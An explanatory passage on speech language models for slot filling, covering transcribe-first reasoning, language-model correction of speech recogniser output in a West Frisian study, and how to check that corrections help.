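Making a speech model write a transcript first is one way to keep it closer to what the user said. Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *Slot Filling as a Reasoning Task for SpeechLLMs*, trained models to transcribe the speech, list the possible values and then fill the slots. This raised F1 from 69.2 to 77.4 with a basic 8-billion-parameter Llama model inside, but lowered it from 75.5 to 63.4 with Qwen3 4B. Training Qwen3 4B on both direct answers and written reasoning raised its F1 to 78.8 for direct answers and 79.9 with reasoning. Writing "rap" before choosing a genre might prevent the switch to "rock", but the study did not test for that kind of error.

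### Correcting the transcript

A developer who wants to keep the tagger can instead have a language model correct the recogniser's transcript before tagging. This needs no retraining but depends on a strong language model. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers. They gave each language model the recogniser's five best guesses for a sentence and asked for a corrected version.

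On a public collection of recordings, GPT-5.1 reduced the word error rate from 13.5% to 8.9%. Those sentences might have been in its pretraining data, so the researchers also recorded sentences from a storybook with no online version and others written for the study. On these new recordings, the error rate fell from 21.1% to 13.8%, which shows the improvement did not depend on memorised text. The much smaller Qwen3-8B raised the error rate slightly on the public recordings and barely lowered it on the new ones.

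Allowing GPT-5.1 to write its own version was important, because the error rate on the public recordings was 12.1% when it could only choose one of the five guesses. But writing its own version also let it introduce mistakes. On the new recordings, it corrected 1,129 errors, left 1,498 uncorrected and added 222, and it made 7.5% of the sentences worse.

For slot filling, which words are corrected matters more than how many. A language model could easily restore "3 people" from "free people", because the rest of the request suggests a number. The request usually gives less evidence about an unfamiliar place name, and the model may replace the name with a better-known one. The tagger would then label the wrong town with confidence.

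Heavy noise makes correction from text alone less reliable. *Denoising GER* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also gives the language model information from the audio, which improved accuracy even in kinds of noise it was not trained on.

The instructions should also ask the model to correct misheard words without rephrasing the request. In Hu and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 7% to 8% lower on spoken questions whose wording had only been tightened than on the written questions, about the same as with no rewrite. Compression lowered accuracy much further. A developer can check the correction step by running the tagger on raw and corrected transcripts of the same recordings and counting how many values the correction repaired and how many it broke.
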